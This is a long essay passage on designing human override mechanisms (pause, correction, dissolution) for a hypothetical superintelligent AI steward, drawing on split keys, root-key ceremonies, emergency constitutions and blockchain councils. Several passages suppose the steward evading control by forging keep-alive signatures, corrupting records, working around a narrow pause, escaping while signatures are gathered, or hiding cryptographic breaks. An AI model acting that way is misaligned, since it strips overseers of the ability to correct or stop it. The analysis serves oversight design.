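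Backups that share a network can still fail together. In 2010 a single launch center transmitted in the wrong time slot and disrupted contact with 50 missiles. American Forces Press Service, the Pentagon's news agency, reported that other systems kept the missiles secure, but security teams needed several hours to inspect every site in person. Blair describes a cruder backup from the Cold War. When a panel wrongly showed that a missile was about to launch, a team would rush to park a truck on top of the silo, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile as the lid opened.

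The Minuteman's canceling votes may be the most useful part of the system for countries without a key. A council could use a similar rule to let a country delay an override without letting it block one forever. Each of the 60 managed countries might have the right to delay dissolution for a month while it prepared its grid or argued its case, with the steward paused in the meantime if it was dangerous. The delays would have to run at the same time, because countries using them one after another could keep the steward in office for five years.

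## Split keys: the internet's root key and a lost election key

Some early nuclear locks allowed two people to each hold half of a four-digit code. This is a poor way to split a secret, because anyone with two of the digits has only 100 combinations left to try instead of 10,000, and if either person dies, the other has to guess. An override council would need to divide a code so that a set number of holders could use it together, while any smaller group learned nothing about it.

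The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in his 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*. The paper begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. Shamir's solution uses a curve instead of ordinary padlocks, which would require 462 locks and 252 keys for each scientist.

### How Shamir's scheme works

Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. Shamir represents the secret as the height where a curve crosses the vertical axis, then gives each holder a different point on that curve. If three holders must agree, he uses a parabola, because two points are not enough to draw it.

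Suppose the secret is 7 and there are five holders. A *dealer*, the person who creates the shares, picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 5, and writes *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*². All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Holder 2, for example, gets *f*(2) = 7 + 6 + 20 = 33, which leaves a remainder of 16.

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
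| Share | 15 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 11 |

The first three holders recover the secret by computing 3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7. Other groups of three use different multipliers. Holders 3, 4 and 5 compute 10·10 − 15·14 + 6·11 = −44, which is also 7 modulo 17.

Now suppose a thief has only the shares of holders 1 and 2. By the same formula, the secret is 3·15 − 3·16 plus holder 3's share, which is that share minus 3. Holder 3's share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret is too. The thief knows no more about the secret than someone with no shares. A real scheme would replace 17 with a prime number dozens of digits long, so that guessing would be hopeless.

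Shamir recommends setting *n* = 2*k* − 1, as in a 4-of-7 scheme, which still works after three shares are lost and stays secure even if a thief has copied three of the remaining four. He also notes that *k* and *n* can be chosen to give a large enough majority the power to act and a large enough minority the power to block action. Some holders can have more shares than others. In his example of a company that requires three shares to sign a check, the president has three and can sign alone.

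### Removing the dealer

Everyone has to trust the dealer, who knows the whole secret and could keep a copy or hand out faulty shares. A faulty share is especially dangerous for an override, because the holders might discover it only in an emergency.

*Verifiable secret sharing* lets holders check their shares in advance. In one version, the dealer publishes *g*⁷, *g*³ and *g*⁵, where *g* is a public number, using a number system in which it is impractical to work back from *g*⁷ to 7 when the numbers are large. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so holder 1 can multiply the three published values to get *g*¹⁵ and check that it equals *g* raised to the share received. A share of 15 would pass, but a share of 14 would not.

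The holders can also create the key without a dealer. Each one secretly picks a number, splits it among all five by Shamir's method, and adds up the shares they receive. If they pick 2, 4, 9, 1 and 8, the sum is 24, so the joint key is 7 (24 modulo 17). No holder knows the joint key, but each one's total is a valid share of it. The details are hard to get right. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, or IACR (2024), announced a paper showing that one of the few full descriptions of this method for elections was insecure.

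The key is also vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because whoever controls the computer can see the whole key. Shamir's check-signing device builds a temporary copy of the key and then destroys it, but a tampered device could keep the copy. A *threshold signature* avoids this by never assembling the key. In one family of signatures, signing a message means turning it into a number *m* and raising *m* to the power of the key. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can each raise *m* to the power of their own share and submit *m*¹⁵, *m*¹⁶ and *m*¹⁰. Anyone can then combine these with the same multipliers as before, since 3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7, to get *m*⁷, the same result the full key would have produced. A steward's key holders could sign an order from different continents this way, and the switch would only have to check one signature.

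A steward might govern for decades, giving a thief time to steal shares one by one. The holders can guard against this by renewing their shares, which means adding the values of a random curve that equals zero at *x* = 0. Adding 4*x* + 2*x*² changes the first three shares to 4, 15 and 6, which still give 7. But a thief who stole holder 1's old share and the new shares of holders 2 and 3 would compute 3·15 − 3·15 + 6 = 6 instead. Renewal works only if people destroy their old shares, since any three old ones still recover the key, and nobody can prove that a retired holder has done so.

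### The internet's root key

One of the best-documented split-key systems protects the domain name system, the internet's address book. The top level, or *root*, of the domain name system has carried digital signatures since 2010 so that computers can detect forged addresses. The chain of signatures starts from a single key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in two guarded buildings, in California and Virginia. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, a list kept by the ICANN unit that runs the system, people usually gather four times a year to use the key, each time signing the working keys for a three-month period.

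Each building has its own seven officers, and three of them must take part before the device containing the key will work. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), no officer may be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root's records. Each officer carries a metal key to a deposit box that contains a smart card. The policy sets the PIN of every card to 11223344 and publishes it. The protection comes from the cards, the safes and the witnesses, so the PIN doesn't create false confidence the way the Minuteman's eight zeros did.

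Seven other people hold shares of a key that decrypts the backups. If every device failed, five of the seven would have to bring their shares to one of the buildings. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share. Three missing shareholders would be enough to stop a recovery, while stopping an ordinary ceremony would take five absent officers.

APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), by one of the officers who had flown in for a ceremony in California, describes how a failed lock delayed it by three days. On 11 February 2020, the day before the ceremony was due, technicians were replacing the locks on two safes when one of the old locks failed and the safe would not open. ICANN found three officers who could stay longer, the minimum for a ceremony, and a locksmith started drilling. He expected the job to take a few hours, but it took two days. The officers held the ceremony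 on the evening of 15 February. Users noticed nothing, because the existing signatures were valid for several more weeks.

A lower threshold would not have helped, because every officer needed something from the same safe. The pandemic soon caused a similar problem, because the officers could not travel. Domain Incite, a news site about the domain industry, reported that the signature checks would start failing in July unless somebody held a ceremony. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* describes the compromise, in which four officers sent their metal keys to ICANN and its staff stood in for them on 23 April. The staff produced enough signatures to last nine months instead of three, The Register (2020) reported.

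Before the ceremony, Sergey Myasoedov had warned on a public mailing list that using the cards without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. His concern was reasonable, though ICANN had little choice. The root's signatures expire within weeks, so the system works like a slow version of Nitzberg's keep-alive message, and the officers can in theory stop it by staying away. Once the staff had stored nine months of signatures, staying away would have had no effect until the following spring. A steward's key holders would likewise lose their power to stop it if they signed keep-alive messages in advance.

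Even in normal times, the officers' power to refuse is weak. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes if too few officers are available and time is running out. If neither building is accessible, staff may create a temporary key elsewhere. The procedure is meant for officers who cannot come, but staff could also drill open the box of an officer who refused. The officers can therefore make a misuse of the key public, and perhaps delay it, but they do not have a firm veto.

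### The election nobody could count

The opposite problem arose in 2025 at the IACR, the professional association of the people who design such schemes. Its members voted online for three directors and four officers between 17 October and 16 November, according to Daily Friend's *human fumble foxes crypto fiends* (2025). Three trustees each held part of the key to decrypt the result, and the association required all three parts so that no two trustees could secretly read the votes.

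One trustee then lost his part. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the announcement, which called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said the result was technically impossible to obtain. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, identifies the trustee as Moti Yung, a distinguished cryptographer. The association annulled the vote and ran it again, this time allowing any two of three trustees to decrypt the result. It also adopted written procedures for handling the keys, and Michel Abdalla replaced Yung, as DIGIT reported.

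If each trustee has a 1 percent chance of losing a key, the old rule, which needs all three keys, fails in about one election in 33. The new 2-of-3 rule fails only if at least two trustees lose their keys, which happens about once in 3,400 elections. But the new rule also lets two dishonest trustees read the votes, instead of requiring all three.

The association could repeat its election. People who lost the only key to a steward's off switch might have no second chance, and they might not discover the loss until they needed the key. The yearly check on the internet's recovery shares is an easy precaution against this, and a similar check would have made sense for the association too, since experts evidently lose keys like anyone else.

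### Choosing a threshold for seven holders

Suppose a steward has seven key holders. Each has a 5 percent chance of being captured and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when needed, and all of these events are independent. Wrongful use happens if at least *k* holders are captured. A needed override fails if fewer than *k* can be reached, assuming that everyone who can be reached consents. The binomial formula gives these chances:

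| Threshold | Wrongful use | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 30% | almost nil |
| 2 of 7 | 4.4% | 0.0006% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.00001% | 15% |
| 7 of 7 | almost nil | 52% |

If any one of the seven holders can act alone, there is almost a one-in-three chance that someone hostile controls the steward's override. Requiring all seven to act makes the override fail more than half the time, even if no one is hostile.

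The best threshold is in the middle and depends on which error is worse. If wrongful use and failure to act are equally bad and equally likely to come up, 4-of-7 is best. If failing to act is more than about 1.4 times as bad as wrongful use, 3-of-7 is better. That could easily be the case for a brief pause, but a higher threshold makes more sense for dissolution.

These figures understate how often a needed override would fail, because captured holders can also refuse to take part. Counting them as absent raises the failure rate of the 4-of-7 rule from 0.27 percent to about 1.1 percent.

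The designers of the root ceremonies did a similar calculation. According to the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes the internet's development, they wanted less than a one-in-a-million chance of a successful conspiracy if 5 percent of the participants were dishonest. Requiring three of seven officers would not achieve this by itself, since the risk would still be 0.38 percent, as the table shows. The remaining protection has to come from other people, such as the staff who control the safes.

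### When holders fail together

This arithmetic depends on the holders being independent, and real ones seldom are. Suppose four of the seven live in one country, and there is a 5 percent chance that its government forces all four to obey. Each of the four still has a 5 percent chance of being captured, but the chance of wrongful use under the 4-of-7 rule rises from 0.02 percent to 5 percent, more than 250 times as high. A 5-of-7 rule would lower it to about 0.7 percent, because the government would also need one of the other three holders.

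But a 5-of-7 rule also lets any three holders block an override, so a government that controlled the same four could stop one. To prevent both abuses, no country should have influence over more than two of the seven holders. The same limit should apply to employers, creditors and anyone else the holders depend on.

A steward could defeat any threshold, even 7-of-7, by deceiving all seven holders with the same false evidence, much as a forged order could fool every missile crew. The holders would do better to get their evidence from separate sources that the steward does not control.

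The root key shows how a group can look more independent than it is. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 officers and recovery shareholders from 17 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and China. But both buildings are in the United States, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* tells the volunteers to keep a valid US visa if they need one. The list describes only one of the fourteen officers as American, and that officer serves in Virginia. If the United States barred foreigners from entering, neither building could gather the three officers needed to use the key, and staff would have to drill open the safe deposit boxes that hold the officers' smartcards.

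A different design might have been fairer to other countries. In 2008 the US government considered *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which several organizations would each have held a share of the root key itself. If those organizations had been in different countries, no single government could have taken the whole key by seizing a building. For a steward that manages 60 countries' power grids, that protection would justify the slower meetings. States could also hold the shares themselves, but their alliances and rivalries would influence how they used them.

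### What a key cannot do

A split key determines who can give a valid order, but it can't make the steward obey. If the steward controls the computers that check the signature, it could alter the checking program and ignore every order. The check would have to run on separate equipment, next to a breaker that the steward could not reach.

The people who maintain that equipment have power of their own. The root key matters only because network operators have set their computers to trust it. If ICANN published a replacement, those operators would have to accept it before it worked, which is slow but makes a secret substitution difficult. A steward's data centers could follow the same pattern. Each site would check orders against the council's public key and refuse to change that key without open notice, so the laboratory could not quietly replace it with its own.

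Signatures also rely on mathematical problems that people believe, perhaps wrongly, are hard to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will nevertheless move their systems to these standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

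The companies did not name the affected algorithms. The root key uses RSA-2048, and bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings did not break it. Newer algorithms can be vulnerable too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

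Someone who can forge signatures doesn't need to capture any key holders. A hostile state could forge an order to pause the steward and black out its enemies. Under a keep-alive scheme, a steward could forge the messages that keep it running, even after every holder had refused to sign. A superintelligence would also be more likely than anyone else to discover how to forge signatures, and it would have no reason to tell anyone.

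The council would therefore need to be able to replace its keys quickly. Under ICANN's disaster plan, if somebody works out the root key mathematically, the staff must choose a suitable algorithm and generate a new key. But routine replacement is slow. ICANN generated the present root key in April 2024 and began signing with it only on 11 October 2026, as Japan's domain registry, JPRS (2026), confirmed. The council should keep a spare key ready, based on different mathematics, and have every switch already set to accept it.

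Shamir's basic scheme does not have this weakness, because two shares in the earlier example leave all 17 possible secrets equally likely, and no faster computer or mathematical discovery can rule any of them out. The extensions are more fragile, because anyone who learned to work back from *g*⁷ to 7 could recover the secret from the values the dealer published, and a threshold signature is as easy to forge as an ordinary one.

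A council could avoid signatures by using Shamir's scheme to split a one-time code. The holders would assemble the code at the switch, which would compare it with a copy stored inside, much as launch crews compare a message with the codes in their safe. An attacker would then gain nothing by breaking a signature scheme. But the switch would contain the whole code, so the council would have to trust whoever guarded it.

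## Quick pause by a few, lasting decisions by many: emergency constitutions and blockchain councils

A council that had split its key safely would still have to decide how many key holders must approve each kind of order. A pause should need fewer approvals than dissolution, but how many fewer depends on how sure the holders must be before they act.

### How sure the holders need to be

Let *p* be the probability that the steward is failing, *L* the harm if people leave a failing steward alone, and *C* the harm if they act against a steward that was working properly. The expected harm is *pL* from leaving the steward alone and (1 − *p*)*C* from acting. Acting is therefore worth it when *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*).

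If *L* is 99 and the loss from a wrongful pause is 1, a pause is justified when the probability that it is needed exceeds 1 percent. If the loss from a wrongful dissolution is 50, dissolution is justified only when the probability that it is needed exceeds 50/149, or about 34 percent.

People who can pause the steward quickly can take longer over every other decision, because waiting does much less harm during a pause. A pause therefore further raises the probability needed to justify immediate dissolution. Suppose it cuts the harm of waiting another month from 99 to 5. Dissolving the steward now instead of next month then requires a probability above 50/55, or 91 percent.

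To turn these probabilities into votes, suppose that ten holders are each independently right eight times in ten, and that before anyone examines the steward, the chance that it is failing is 1 percent. A holder is four times as likely to vote for action if the steward is failing as if it isn't, so each vote for action multiplies the odds of failure by four, and each vote against divides them by four.

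If one holder raises the alarm before anyone else has answered, the probability rises to 4 percent, which is enough for a pause. Once all ten have voted, five votes for action leave it at 1 percent, six raise it to 14 percent, seven to 72 percent and eight to 98 percent. A pause would then need six votes, and dissolving a steward that was already paused would need eight.

That gap is smaller than one might expect. The arithmetic supports letting very few holders start a pause while the others are still waking up, but it does not support requiring near-unanimity for dissolution. Any argument for that requirement has to rest on the holders' lack of independence or on what people lose when others overrule them.

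### The price of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied the losses of people who are overruled. They imagined someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions would come up. That person faces two kinds of loss. The first is harm from decisions that others impose, which becomes less likely as more people have to agree and impossible when everyone has a veto. The second is the time and effort spent bargaining, which rises steeply near unanimity because each holdout can demand concessions. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two losses, so it varies with the kind of decision, and a simple majority has no special status.

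As an invented example, suppose *k* of ten holders must agree before acting, the harm from being overruled is *s*(10 − *k*)², and the harm from delay in reaching agreement is *dk*². Total harm is lowest at *k* = 10*s*/(*s* + *d*). If delay matters four times as much as being overruled, as it might for an emergency pause, the best threshold is 2 of 10. If the weights are reversed, it is 8 of 10.

Blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain, offer some data on how long different groups take to respond to an emergency. Many have emergency switches in case of theft. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, examined 52 interventions whose timing they could verify. Small groups of key holders typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes and designated councils in 60 to 90 minutes, while votes took days or weeks.

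Votes nevertheless had the highest success rate, 88 percent, against 54 percent for councils and 38 percent for small groups. Elem and Talmon warn that the 88 percent comes from only five cases, and that voters were often recovering money after someone else had already stopped the theft. In May 2025, for example, thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The operators of Sui's computers froze $162 million of it by refusing to process the thieves' transactions. A vote with 90.9 percent support then authorized the recovery of the frozen money. A vote would have been far too slow to stop the theft, but without one the operators would have had a much weaker claim to reassign the money.

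### Section 37 of South Africa's constitution

South Africa's constitution handles emergencies in a similar order. Under section 37, which Acts Online reproduces, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and later ones need at least 60 percent. ICT Policy Africa's *Bill of Rights* also requires a public debate before each extension and lets the courts review the emergency.

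The Assembly has 400 seats, so 201 members can grant the first extension and 240 must support each later one. The number of members needed to block an extension therefore falls from 200 to 161. But a higher threshold helps only if no single party can meet it. The African National Congress held more than 60 percent of the seats until 2019, and could have renewed an emergency indefinitely if its members had voted together.

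A government can also avoid the rule. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, South Africa's government relied instead on disaster legislation, which let a minister renew the measures month by month without a vote in the Assembly. The measures lasted about two years. A steward's rules on pauses would need to cover anything with the same effect as a pause, such as endless "maintenance" or cutting power to a data center.

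### Ackerman's rising majorities

After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a steeper version for the United States. "The Emergency Constitution" (Ackerman, 2004) would let the president act alone only briefly, then require Congress to keep renewing the emergency by growing majorities. The table takes specific numbers from a version published in The American Prospect and applies them to the 100-member Senate.

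| Stage | Votes needed | Blocking group |
|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None, the president acts alone | None |
| Next two months | 51 | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80 | 21 |

This "supermajoritarian escalator" is meant to end all but the worst emergencies fairly soon, which makes sense only if returning to ordinary law is safe. Restarting a paused steward means switching on a machine that may be dangerous. After about six months, when extending the pause would take 80 percent of the vote, 21 senators could force the restart, and a steward that wanted to run again would need to win over only those 21. The majority required to extend a pause should therefore stop rising well below 80 percent.

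Time limits also don't restrict what officials do before the time runs out. *The Priority of Morality* (Cole 2004) begins its critique of Ackerman's proposal with the US attorney general's campaign of preventive detention after the 2001 attacks. Two weeks would be plenty of time to copy a paused steward or rewrite its goals, which is another reason to deny key holders access to its machinery.

### Nine signatures on Arbitrum

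The blockchain network Arbitrum has tested a split between quick and slow decisions. It processes transactions for Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Owners of its ARB token govern it, voting in proportion to their holdings. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* also sets up an elected Security Council of 12 members, half of whom face replacement each year. In a security emergency, any nine can change the network's software at once, but they must publish a full report afterwards. No organization should have more than three seats, because four members could block any action.

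Token holders vote on ordinary changes to the software. A change needs more votes for than against and a minimum turnout, and it must go through several waiting periods that together take at least 42 days. People who dislike the change can use that time to withdraw their money. The council may also make routine changes without a vote. These require the same nine signatures as emergency changes, but they must go through the waiting periods, which emergency changes skip.

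The council has used this power several times recently. According to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), the council learned of a software bug at 12:23 p.m. on 13 October 2025, and 11 of its 12 members were available to join a call. The fix took effect at 2:30 p.m. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes another fix, in May 2026, that took nearly three days. In both cases, the council signed and carried out the change about 40 minutes after it was prepared. The rest of the time was spent understanding the problem and working out what to sign. A steward's council could save those hours by preparing its pause orders in advance.

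The May flaw would have let anyone stop the token holders' constitutional votes from taking effect. Token holders can use those votes to restrict or abolish the council, so they were relying on the council to protect their power over it. The council did protect that power, and the flaw would have taken a week to exploit anyway. But a steward's wider assembly should have some way to act without going through the council.

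The council's most controversial action came in April 2026, after thieves stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project. Some $71 million reached Arbitrum. On the night of 20 April, the council temporarily rewrote a contract so it could send a transaction as if it were the thief. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) explains that this moved the money, without the thief's key, to an address from which only a vote of token holders could release it.

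Users who replied to the Arbitrum Foundation online largely approved. One, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the same method could impersonate anybody on the network, and others asked for published criteria for using it. They were right to worry, because the power the council used to freeze some money would also have let it rewrite anything.

Unfreezing money takes much longer. In late October 2026 the council froze 8,426 units of Ethereum's currency and 74.6 million ARB after a theft from the exchange Binance. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that a vote on returning them was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days. The freeze will last almost eight weeks even if nothing goes wrong. In the Kelp case, creditors with claims against North Korea also obtained a US court order restricting the money. A judge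 later modified the order to allow a transfer, according to Index.vn.

A slow release is tolerable for stolen money because the delay makes victims wait but doesn't cut off anyone's water supply. The same rule would be disastrous for a steward that ran power grids.

### Guardians who can only stop

A group can act quickly with much less power than Arbitrum's council has. For example, Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, gave a *pause guardian* the ability to halt new borrowing. Restarting borrowing or rewriting the software required a vote, and the guardian could never stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing deposits. The equivalent for a steward would be a guardian who could suspend its new projects but could not interrupt people's electricity supply.

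ENS DAO, which runs a naming service on Ethereum, has a council with a different narrow power. Any four of its eight members can cancel a malicious proposal that the token holders have passed, but they cannot propose or amend anything. Whoever captured the council could cancel every proposal, including one to remove it. ENS DAO explains that this is why anyone can strip the council of its role after two years. That prevents a permanent deadlock, but two years is a long time to wait if the council is blocking a proposal to dissolve a failing steward.

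Some services have given up emergency powers or moved to do so. The lending service MakerDAO, now called Sky, dropped its emergency shutdown mechanism, which Elem and Talmon note could have been triggered maliciously. StakeWise, another Ethereum service, used an emergency power in November 2025 to recover $20.7 million and then began a vote on renouncing it. Neither choice would suit a steward, which could become dangerous long after people had stopped worrying about it.

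### Three tiers for a steward

These cases suggest a scheme with 12 guardians and an assembly of all 193 countries.

| Order | Who decides | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Any 3 guardians | Immediate, for up to 3 days |
| Extend the pause | 7 guardians, then a majority of the assembly, then 60 percent | Up to 21 days, then 30 days at a time |
| Correct | 9 guardians and 60 percent of the assembly | After 30 days' notice |
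| Dissolve | Two-thirds of the assembly, including most managed countries, in two votes | Votes 90 days apart |

Any seven guardians could also lift a pause during its first 21 days. After that, the assembly could lift it by a majority.

Requiring three of the twelve guardians to order the first pause is a compromise between speed and protection against capture. If each guardian has an independent 5 percent chance of being captured, a hostile outsider would control at least one of them 46 percent of the time, but at least three only about 2 percent of the time. The three who order a pause should not control when it ends, since they could then demand something in return for restoring the electricity. The other nine can therefore lift the pause without them.

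Three captured guardians could still order a new pause every time the last one ended, which would in effect dissolve the steward without a vote. One remedy is to let each guardian join only one pause in any 90 days. The three could then stop the steward for only 3 days out of 90, and the other nine could still respond to a real emergency. Even if all 12 worked in separate groups of three, they could stop it for only 12 days. The rule penalizes guardians who raise a false alarm in good faith, so the assembly should be able to let them join another pause sooner.

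The assembly could also abuse its own power slowly. Sixty percent of the countries could renew a pause every month for years, even without the two-thirds needed for dissolution. Elem and Talmon note that Israel has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948, partly because other laws depend on it. Companies that sold backup power during a long pause would have a similar interest in prolonging it. After six months, the assembly should therefore have to vote on correcting or dissolving the steward. If neither proposal passed, the steward would return in stages, starting with the services that human operators could most easily take back.

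A dangerous steward could also wait out a pause that expires automatically. If investigators needed its records to prove that it was failing, it could corrupt those records before they finished. The guardians would need copies outside its control before any pause began. Even then, a clever steward might leave nothing incriminating in the records, and a fixed deadline would favor it.

The power to pause should not expire in the same way. Balancer, an exchange service on Ethereum, had built some trading pools that nobody could pause after a certain date. When thieves attacked in November 2025, the team paused newer pools whose deadline had not passed but could not pause the older ones. Elem and Talmon would let such a power lapse only after the software had met specific security tests. No comparable test exists for a superintelligence, so the guardians' office should stay in place, and its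 holders should face regular reelection.

Correction needs a delay for a different reason, which is to give people time to catch and stop a fraudulent change. On 1 April 2026, thieves drained about $285 million in twelve minutes from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to Travers Smith, they had posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own to win trust. They then obtained what amounted to a signed blank check from Drift's security council, and there was no waiting period in which anyone could cancel it. With 30 days' notice, engineers in many countries could examine a proposed change to the steward before it took effect.

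Some flaws must be fixed in less than 30 days. For those, nine guardians could return the steward to an earlier version that the assembly had approved, but they could not write a new one. If the flaw had been there from the start, reverting would not help, and the steward would have to stay paused while engineers worked on a repair.

### When a pause costs lives

All of this assumes that a short pause does little harm, which may be false for a steward that runs hospitals and power grids. Suppose two billion people live in the managed countries, and a day without electricity kills one in 100,000 of them. This is roughly the death rate that the epidemiologists Anderson and Bell estimated for New York City in the August 2003 blackout. A one-day pause would then kill about 20,000 people.

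If the failing steward would otherwise kill two million people, the *C*/(*C* + *L*) rule still justifies a pause when the probability of failure is about 1 percent. If it would kill 100,000, the threshold is about 17 percent, and a single guardian's alarm would fall far short of that. Later days of a pause could be worse than the first because generators run out of fuel. This is a better reason to require rising majorities for extending a pause than the days already lost, since no vote can recover those.

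The obvious way to save lives is to stop fewer of the steward's functions. Guardians could freeze its new decisions, outside communications and changes to its own code, while simple software or human operators kept the grids running. If this partial freeze killed 200 people instead of 20,000, it would be justified at 0.2 percent even in the milder case. Elem and Talmon found that on blockchains, freezing particular accounts or functions contained thefts about as often as stopping a whole service or network, and slightly faster.

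But a dangerous system has more ways around a narrow pause than a broad one. When the operators of the Sonic blockchain froze a thief's account in November 2025, 78.5 percent of the money still escaped, because the thief had authorized another account to move it. A superintelligent steward could probably find a similar workaround in a grid it had run for years.

The first tier could therefore let three guardians order a narrow pause but require seven to stop the steward completely. If each guardian had a 10 percent chance of being unreachable, fewer than seven would be available only about once in 2,000 attempts. Collecting the extra signatures might take 40 minutes, as it did on Arbitrum, and a steward trying to escape could use all of that time.

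## A few states signing together: chip rules and a draft US–China agreement

A 193-country assembly would take years to set up, and the strongest states might ignore it. A simpler plan is to give the authority to correct or dissolve a steward to the few states that could build or wreck one anyway. Two detailed proposals from 2025 would have such states share control of AI development, though neither was written for a steward.

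One proposal puts the rules inside the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor, the *guarantee processor*, which can verify what the chip is doing and block forbidden work. The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie work out how states might share that power. The chips could, for instance, block the training of a model above a certain size unless it passed safety checks.

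### How the rulebook changes

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small number of *approvers*, probably major states or groups of states, each hold a signing key. A chip accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them. Each version of the rules has an expiry date, perhaps three months away, after which the chip locks down until its owner installs a newer version. Without expiry dates, a state could put off installing stricter rules until its rivals had installed them, and would then be the only one still able to break them.

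If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones. With five approvers, the thresholds would be:

| Decision | Signatures needed | Blocking group |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt new rules | 5 | 1 |
| Extend the old rules | 3 | 3 |

The chips therefore lock down only if three of the five refuse an extension. This works like Nitzberg's keep-alive message, but with months between messages instead of a minute. That would be far too slow for pausing a failing steward, which would need a separate, much faster switch.

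### The case for unanimity

Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity because it makes the rules hard to abuse. Under a k-of-n threshold, a large enough group of states could slow a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or pressure a leading country into sharing its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to demand enough votes to block new rules on its own.

They give that number as *n* − *k*, but it is *n* − *k* + 1, the number of votes needed to block a decision. If new rules need seven of ten votes, two states could each hold the four votes needed to block them, but a third could not. To give three states a veto, the threshold would have to rise to eight, with three votes for each of them and one for the rest of the world. A voting system that satisfied three great powers would therefore come very close to requiring unanimity among them.

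There is also a case for requiring supermajorities. Aarne and Petrie note that this requirement could restrain a state that had become too powerful, and that states might accept it if none knew which of them would be outvoted. Buchanan and Tullock's imaginary voter chooses a rule under much the same uncertainty.

The main drawback of unanimity is that a new restriction has to wait for the approver most tolerant of risk. For example, five approvers might support a restriction once they thought the probability of disaster had reached 1, 5, 10, 20 and 60 percent respectively. Three of them would support it at 10 percent, but unanimity would require 60 percent. Adding a sixth approver could raise that threshold but never lower it.

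Honest mistakes cause delay as well. If each approver is independently right eight times in ten, unanimity gives these results:

| Approvers | Needed change fails | Wrongful change succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

This is a reasonable trade for correcting a steward that is already paused, but it would be a terrible rule for ordering the pause.

### Hostages and double signatures

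The majority extension is meant to prevent blackmail. Without it, any approver could threaten to let every chip in the world lock down unless the others met its demands. The threat would be most dangerous from a state that had secretly bypassed the locks on its own chips, because its refusal to sign would disable only its rivals' chips.

Letting any single approver extend the old rules would end the blackmail but make cheating easy. A state could publicly sign strict new rules, secretly sign an extension of the old ones, and keep using the old ones in some of its data centers. The chips there would have no way of detecting that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie consider several remedies, and each has a weakness:

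- Requiring a majority for extensions means that one state cannot cheat alone. But if there are only three approvers, any two can hold the third hostage.
- Chips could report which rules they are running and refuse to return to older ones. But a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them in a secret data center.
- Each approver's signing key could sit inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. Nobody has worked out the details.

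Double signing would be worse with a steward. After the key holders agreed to correct it, one of them could keep running the uncorrected version at home, and the others might believe the correction had worked everywhere.

### A shared seat and a minimum service

Smaller states have little reason to join a system in which only great powers sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest these states could act together as one approver. This is a generous offer if approval must be unanimous, because the group could block new rules just as China or the United States could.

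The value of a shared seat to any one country depends on how the group decides. If the 191 other members of the United Nations shared a seat and voted by majority, 96 of them would have to agree before the group could sign. The 60 managed countries in the earlier example could neither give the group's consent nor withhold it on their own. They would be better off with a separate seat, which would let them block any correction that most of them opposed.

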